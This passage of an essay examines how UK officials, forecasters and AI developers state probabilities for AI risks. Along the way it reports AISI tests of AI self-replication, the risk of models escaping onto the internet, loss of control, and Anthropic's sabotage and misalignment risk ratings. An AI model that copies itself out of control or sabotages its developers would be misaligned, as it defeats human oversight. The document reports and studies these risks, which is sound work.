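At the midpoints, the three settled judgements average 0.07, far better than 0.25, but this is very weak evidence of the analysts' accuracy. Someone who had put all three events at 0% would have scored 0, the best possible score. If the midpoints were right and the events independent, the chance that none of the three would happen was 0.85 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 42%. If the true probability of each was only 5%, the chance was 86%. The result is unsurprising in both cases, so readers cannot tell from it whether "unlikely" was the right term or much too high. The events were also not independent, because faster progress makes a slowdown less probable and automated hacking more probable.

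The sample is so small that the one open judgement could change the average from 0.07 to 0.17 if the attacks happen; if they do not, it will stay at 0.07. The attacks happening would not prove the NCSC wrong, since about three in ten "unlikely" events should happen. An assessor would need nearly 40 independent judgements with known outcomes to tell, at the usual standard of two standard errors, whether events called "unlikely" happen 30% of the time rather than 15%.

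Judging these forecasts requires deciding what would fulfil them. "Fully automate computer hacking" could mean that AI carries out one complete attack without help, or that it replaces human hackers altogether. A single laboratory success might satisfy the NCSC's phrase about the "development" of automated attacks, or the phrase might require an attack on a real victim. Reasonable people could also disagree about which attacks are "advanced". The deadlines are ambiguous too. "By 2025" might mean the beginning or the end of that year, and Annex B also gives its period as the next 18 months, which ended in spring 2025. "To 2027" could expire within weeks or in more than a year. These ambiguities probably do not change the answer for the three settled cases, but they might determine it for the open one.

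### Official documents without the yardstick

The NCSC has continued to use the yardstick's terms. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its latest annual review, it judges AI "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. Its autumn 2026 assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends the series to 2028. Other parts of government, and the international report that grew out of the Bletchley summit, describe AI risk differently.

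*Frontier AI*, the UK government discussion paper to which Annex B belongs, calls continued rapid progress "likely" without defining the word. It also quotes numbers from other sources, including surveys in which the median machine learning researcher gave human-level machine intelligence a greater than 10% chance by 2035. The heading above that passage says only that advanced AI agents "might" be developed. The paper and its annex, published for the same summit, therefore use undefined words, defined words and numeric probabilities.

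AISI measures what models can do now. It states that its trends report "should not be read as a forecast", and gives success rates, usually from ten attempts at each task, with standard errors where they apply. These rates are more precise than the yardstick's ranges, but they measure performance on tests rather than the likelihood of future events. Models' success rate on AISI's tests of self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other computers, rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. That does not mean there is a 60% chance that a model will escape onto the internet. AISI says that models are "currently unlikely" to succeed in real conditions, but does not define "unlikely". A reader who knows the yardstick might take this to mean 25 to 35%, though AISI gives no sign that it meant that range.

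GO-Science declines to give probabilities for its scenarios. Its first set, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), describes five possible futures and scores each from 1 to 5 on matters such as capability, safety and global cooperation. For capability, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scores 5 and "AI Disappoints" scores 1. The scores describe what each future would be like, not how probable it is. In the 2026 edition, GO-Science says the likelihood of each scenario is "outside the scope" of its work, and argues that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. This position resembles Kent's rule of using "possible" without a qualifier only for events whose odds nobody can estimate. But GO-Science does not apply it consistently. It writes that by 2030 AI systems "will likely" operate even more autonomously, and that without government intervention AI "could" cause serious and potentially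 existential harms.

The International AI Safety Report, produced by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is not a UK assessment and does not use the yardstick. It tends to report the range of expert opinion. On loss of control, its January 2025 edition said that some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This describes the disagreement honestly, but readers can interpret "likely" and "modest" as differently as they did "serious possibility" in 1951.

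Whether a UK assessment of AI risk uses the yardstick thus depends more on the writers' profession than on how serious the risk is. Intelligence analysts apply it to the use of AI by criminals, terrorists and hostile states. None of the three assessments uses a yardstick term for the chance that people lose control of an AI system.

### What reached the public

Most people learn of these judgements through the news, and the NCSC's own press releases have sometimes left out the uncertainty. In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC said that easier access for novices would "likely" (55 to 75%) contribute to the global ransomware threat. In the press release issued the same day, it said that this access, combined with better targeting, "will contribute". In the release for the 2025 assessment, it likewise said that a divide between organisations "will emerge", though this was a smaller change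 because the assessment had said "almost certainly".

In 2025, UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure* reported "a realistic possibility of critical systems becoming more vulnerable" by 2027, but omitted the probability range that gives "realistic possibility" its meaning and the assumption that defences would lag. The experiments suggest that some readers will have thought the event more likely than not.

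Other reporters moved judgements up or down the scale. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, wrote that AI tools "will likely" improve attackers' ability to exploit known vulnerabilities, where the NCSC had written "almost certainly". On the yardstick, that change lowers the probability by at least 20 percentage points. Greenberg, on the Scottish technology site Digit, reported that developers "will almost certainly" put speed ahead of security, where the NCSC had said only that "there is a risk" of it. Both replacement phrases are yardstick terms, so a reader who looked them up would have found a precise range for a judgement the analysts never made. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, by contrast, quoted the assessment's terms accurately.

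A headline again omitted the uncertainty in November 2026, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned about attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, was headed "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". The Associated Press story, which ABC News ran as *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026), used "will likely face" in its opening sentence. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, had "likely" in the headline. If "likely" has its yardstick meaning here, the NCSC was leaving a 25 to 45% chance that no such attack would come, which its own headline didn't convey.

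## Words or numbers in AI forecasting

A number is harder to misquote than a word. Tech Monitor reported the NCSC's "almost certainly" as "likely", but its reporter would have been unlikely to change 95% to 65%. British officials still prefer words because they worry about false precision. Dhami and Mandel favour numbers, but accept that analysts find them harder to produce and that people with poor numeracy may misunderstand them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how language models communicate risk, makes the same point about numeracy. Dhami and Mandel argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas the problems with words are inherent.

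A separate confidence rating answers the objection about precision. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, discuss a 2007 US estimate that Iran was "unlikely" to enrich enough uranium for a weapon by 2013. That wording could mean a 10% chance or a 40% chance, with high or low confidence in either. An analyst who writes "roughly 10%, with low confidence, because the evidence is speculative" gives a number without overstating the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser also point out that analysts must roughly estimate the probability before they can pick a term from an official scale, so they might as well report the estimate. But the three UK assessments of AI risk contain no confidence ratings, and if they only added numbers, the officials' objection would still apply.

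### What rounding costs

Precise probabilities are worth printing only if the differences between them are informative. If events that forecasters put at 58% happen as often as events they put at 72%, calling both "likely", as the yardstick does, loses no information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using data from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Volunteers gave numeric probabilities on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a particular date. The data contain 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015.

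The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its category and measured how much this worsened the Brier scores. On the official US scale, for example, a forecast of 62% became 67.5%, the middle of "likely". They also tried seven equal categories, three categories (to imitate low, moderate and high confidence) and two (to imitate a bare "we judge"). The table shows the average increase in Brier score. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers in each year.

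| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | US scale, seven terms | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

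The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so low. A forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 if the event does not happen, and rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625.

Verbal scales consistently sacrifice accuracy, as Friedman and colleagues conclude, but with the official seven terms the loss is small for most people, at about 0.001 (0.7% of 0.153). The method also assumes that readers know the midpoint of every range, and misreading a term can reduce accuracy far more than rounding does. Suppose that events which analysts call a "remote chance" happen 2.5% of the time. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 2.5% can expect a Brier score of 0.024. One who takes it to mean 30%, as the median participant in the Dutch experiment did, can expect 0.10, which is four times as bad. The experiments on readers therefore support printing numbers more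 strongly than the tournament does.

The worry about false precision has some support at the ends of the scale. For forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, rounding into seven equal categories made the average score for all forecasters 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. Rounding made superforecasters' scores at these extremes 86% worse on average. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision brought especially large gains on very rare events, but these figures suggest this is true mainly for the best forecasters. Readers of a 2% estimate of an AI catastrophe therefore have reason to ask who produced it.

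### Fewer terms instead

*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a Cipher Brief article by a former US intelligence analyst, proposes moving in the opposite direction by cutting the US scale from seven terms to four. One of the four would be "possible", for 30 to 50%. The article argues that nobody can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and that analysts mostly ignore the present scale. Of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited, only a tiny percentage used it.

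The tournament gives this proposal mixed support. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of categories at which rounding forecasts caused no statistically detectable loss of accuracy. That number averaged 6.1 across questions and exceeded seven for 42% of them. Superforecasters could reliably use 11.3 categories on average, but the estimate from the researchers' statistical model is only about 3.6 for a man of average age and accuracy outside that group. Four terms might therefore suit a typical individual, although a test on one person's forecasts can easily miss small losses. Working in a team and an hour of training each raised the number, and intelligence analysts usually have more teamwork and training than that. Numeracy and education made no detectable difference, which weakens the case for excusing Kent's "poets" from giving numbers.

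### How far geopolitics resembles AI

Many questions about AI, like those in the tournament, concern one-off events and cannot be answered with a formula. Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether such events can have probabilities. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) describe both sides: sceptics, including Mill and Keynes, and those who reply that every event is unique in some way. On the second view, the important thing is the reference class, the set of past events with which a forecaster compares the new one.

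However, tournament participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, while the NCSC's assessments cover about two years and some AI forecasts run to 2100. Friedman and colleagues found that precision helped across the horizons in their data, but they say the data can't show whether it helps in forecasts of several years. The tournament's organisers also had to word every question so that a judge could record the outcome, and "fully automated advanced attacks" would not have met that requirement. The evidence applies best to AI questions with a near deadline and a clear outcome, such as whether a model will reach a given benchmark score by June.

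### Chains and small risks

AI scenarios often have several steps, and numbers let analysts combine the probabilities of those steps. Suppose analysts think it likely that criminals will obtain a model that can run a cyber attack unaided, likely that criminals who obtain it will use it against a power company, and a realistic possibility that such an attack will cut off electricity. The chance of the whole chain is the product of the three probabilities. The yardstick defines "likely" as 55% to 75% and "realistic possibility" as 40% to 50%, so the product ranges from 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.40, or 12%, to 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.50, or 28%. That range covers most of "highly unlikely", the bottom of "unlikely" and the gap between them.

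Multiplying the midpoints gives 19%, so two "likely" steps and a "realistic possibility" combine to make an outcome "highly unlikely". Few readers would guess this from the words. A reader who interpreted the terms as the Dutch participants did would multiply 70%, 70% and 60% and get 29%. If analysts had written 60%, 70% and 45% instead, it would have been clear that they meant 19%.

The term "remote chance" is too broad for rare catastrophes, because it covers risks of both 0.1% and 4%. If each catastrophe would kill a million people, the expected loss is 1,000 lives in one case and 40,000 in the other, a difference that could decide how much a government should spend on prevention. Printing the official range beside the term would not help, because the range itself is too wide. Friedman and Zeckhauser make the same point about the risk of terrorists capturing a Pakistani nuclear weapon,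 noting that even "less than five percent" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million. They suggest that analysts use steps of five percentage points for most probabilities and finer ones, such as 1% or 2%, for small risks, though even these would not separate 0.1% from 0.01%.

### A shared vocabulary for AI safety

In August 2024 a writer on AI safety proposed that the field adopt the IPCC's terms, especially when addressing the public. The writer argued that climate scientists had faced a similar mixture of real disagreement, honest confusion and bad faith, and that defined terms would help the people who were honestly confused. The proposal applied only where authors found words more natural, and the writer thought it was best more often than not to give the numbers.

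One commenter pointed out that British officials already used the PHIA yardstick. It divides the extremes less finely than the IPCC's scale, whose lowest term covers 0 to 1%, but its ranges do not overlap. The commenter did not know which would suit AI safety better. In the same discussion, the proposer defended the IPCC's nested ranges, arguing that researchers seldom want to say something is 56 to 70% likely, that they more often want to say it is at least 66% likely, and that they can state a narrow range if they have one in mind.

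This is a good reason for nested ranges at the top of the scale, where the term sets a minimum. At the bottom, they are a problem for people warning of a catastrophe, who usually want to say that the risk is *at least* 1% or 5%. The IPCC's "unlikely" means 0 to 33%, which sets only a maximum and includes zero. Nested ranges also give wide results when probabilities are multiplied. A chain of two "likely" steps and one that is "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%) has a combined probability of 14 to 66%, compared with 12 to 28% for the similar chain on the yardstick.

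Another commenter suggested putting the probability in brackets after the word, as in "likely (75%)", and the proposer agreed that this was often an improvement. If the figure is the writer's own estimate, this differs from the official combined format, which gives the term's definition. Readers then don't have to guess whether the brackets contain an estimate or a definition, and they can tell "remote chance (0.1%)" from "remote chance (4%)".

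### Whether extinction can have a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to the estimates themselves. An insurer can work out the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of small impacts with physics. There are no comparable past events or reliable theory for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which they can defend only with a good track record on other questions.

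They argue that a track record cannot show whether someone forecasts very small risks well. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, an assessor would need on the order of a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score. The second forecaster's error affects only one event in a hundred and is tiny each time, so luck on the other events affects the scores far more. The trillion figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, which is still more than 250 times as many as Friedman and colleagues had.

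Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the wide disagreement among forecasters. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about existential risks. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. On the yardstick, both figures would be a "remote chance", which would hide the eightfold difference. People can interpret numbers differently too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, a figure Narayanan and Kapoor consider about a thousand times too high for that label.

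Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless wrote that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus asked how much they would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor had put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it does not provide the missing evidence for their own prediction.

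The Metaculus employee mainly argued that probabilities are useful even for unprecedented events, in part because they show how opinion changes as evidence arrives. The site's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% on 28 January 2022, when President Biden was calling an invasion a "distinct possibility". It reached 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. These percentages were more informative than "distinct possibility", the kind of phrase Kent disliked, but they concerned a war that was weeks away. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works in geopolitics, and they support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects.

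Their argument is a strong one against using a 3% chance of extinction in a cost-benefit calculation. However, it does not support using the yardstick instead, because "remote chance" is also a probability estimate and needs the same evidence. Someone persuaded by the argument should decline to estimate the risk at all, as GO-Science does in its scenarios.

### What experts and developers publish

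Researchers have continued to collect numerical forecasts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. According to the question wording published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the results, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely each was by 2030.

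The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The highest of the published figures for the five most severe risks was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That falls in the yardstick's gap between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely". With "pragmatic" measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%, so none fell in the yardstick's "remote chance" range.

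These numbers are easier to interpret than the event they describe. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, or a global loss of privacy, so 21.5% is not the chance of mass death. For financial losses, "severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, which leaves no level for a loss of $50 billion. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

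Numbers in this form are still easy to reuse. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of the world's largest companies, compares the AI risks that firms acknowledge with the experts' figures for "severe or catastrophic" harm. This combined category would not have been possible if the experts had answered in words.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states its main conclusions about risk in words. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) said the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explained this phrase in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by quoting another, that the models "do not pose a significant risk". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, on Claude Opus 4.6, again describes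 the overall risk as "very low but not negligible", without a number.

METR (2026) agreed with that rating in the same words, although it disputed parts of the reasoning. The two organisations may really agree, but if one meant 0.1% and the other 4%, the shared wording would hide the difference, as it did on Kent's Board. Words are also hard to use in calculations. One reader tried to set out Anthropic's argument about misalignment as a product of probabilities, but the terms to multiply were "high", "low", "somewhat low" and "very low".

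In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company acknowledged that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Neither term has a number attached, so a reader cannot tell how much of the change came from a higher risk estimate and how much from extra caution.
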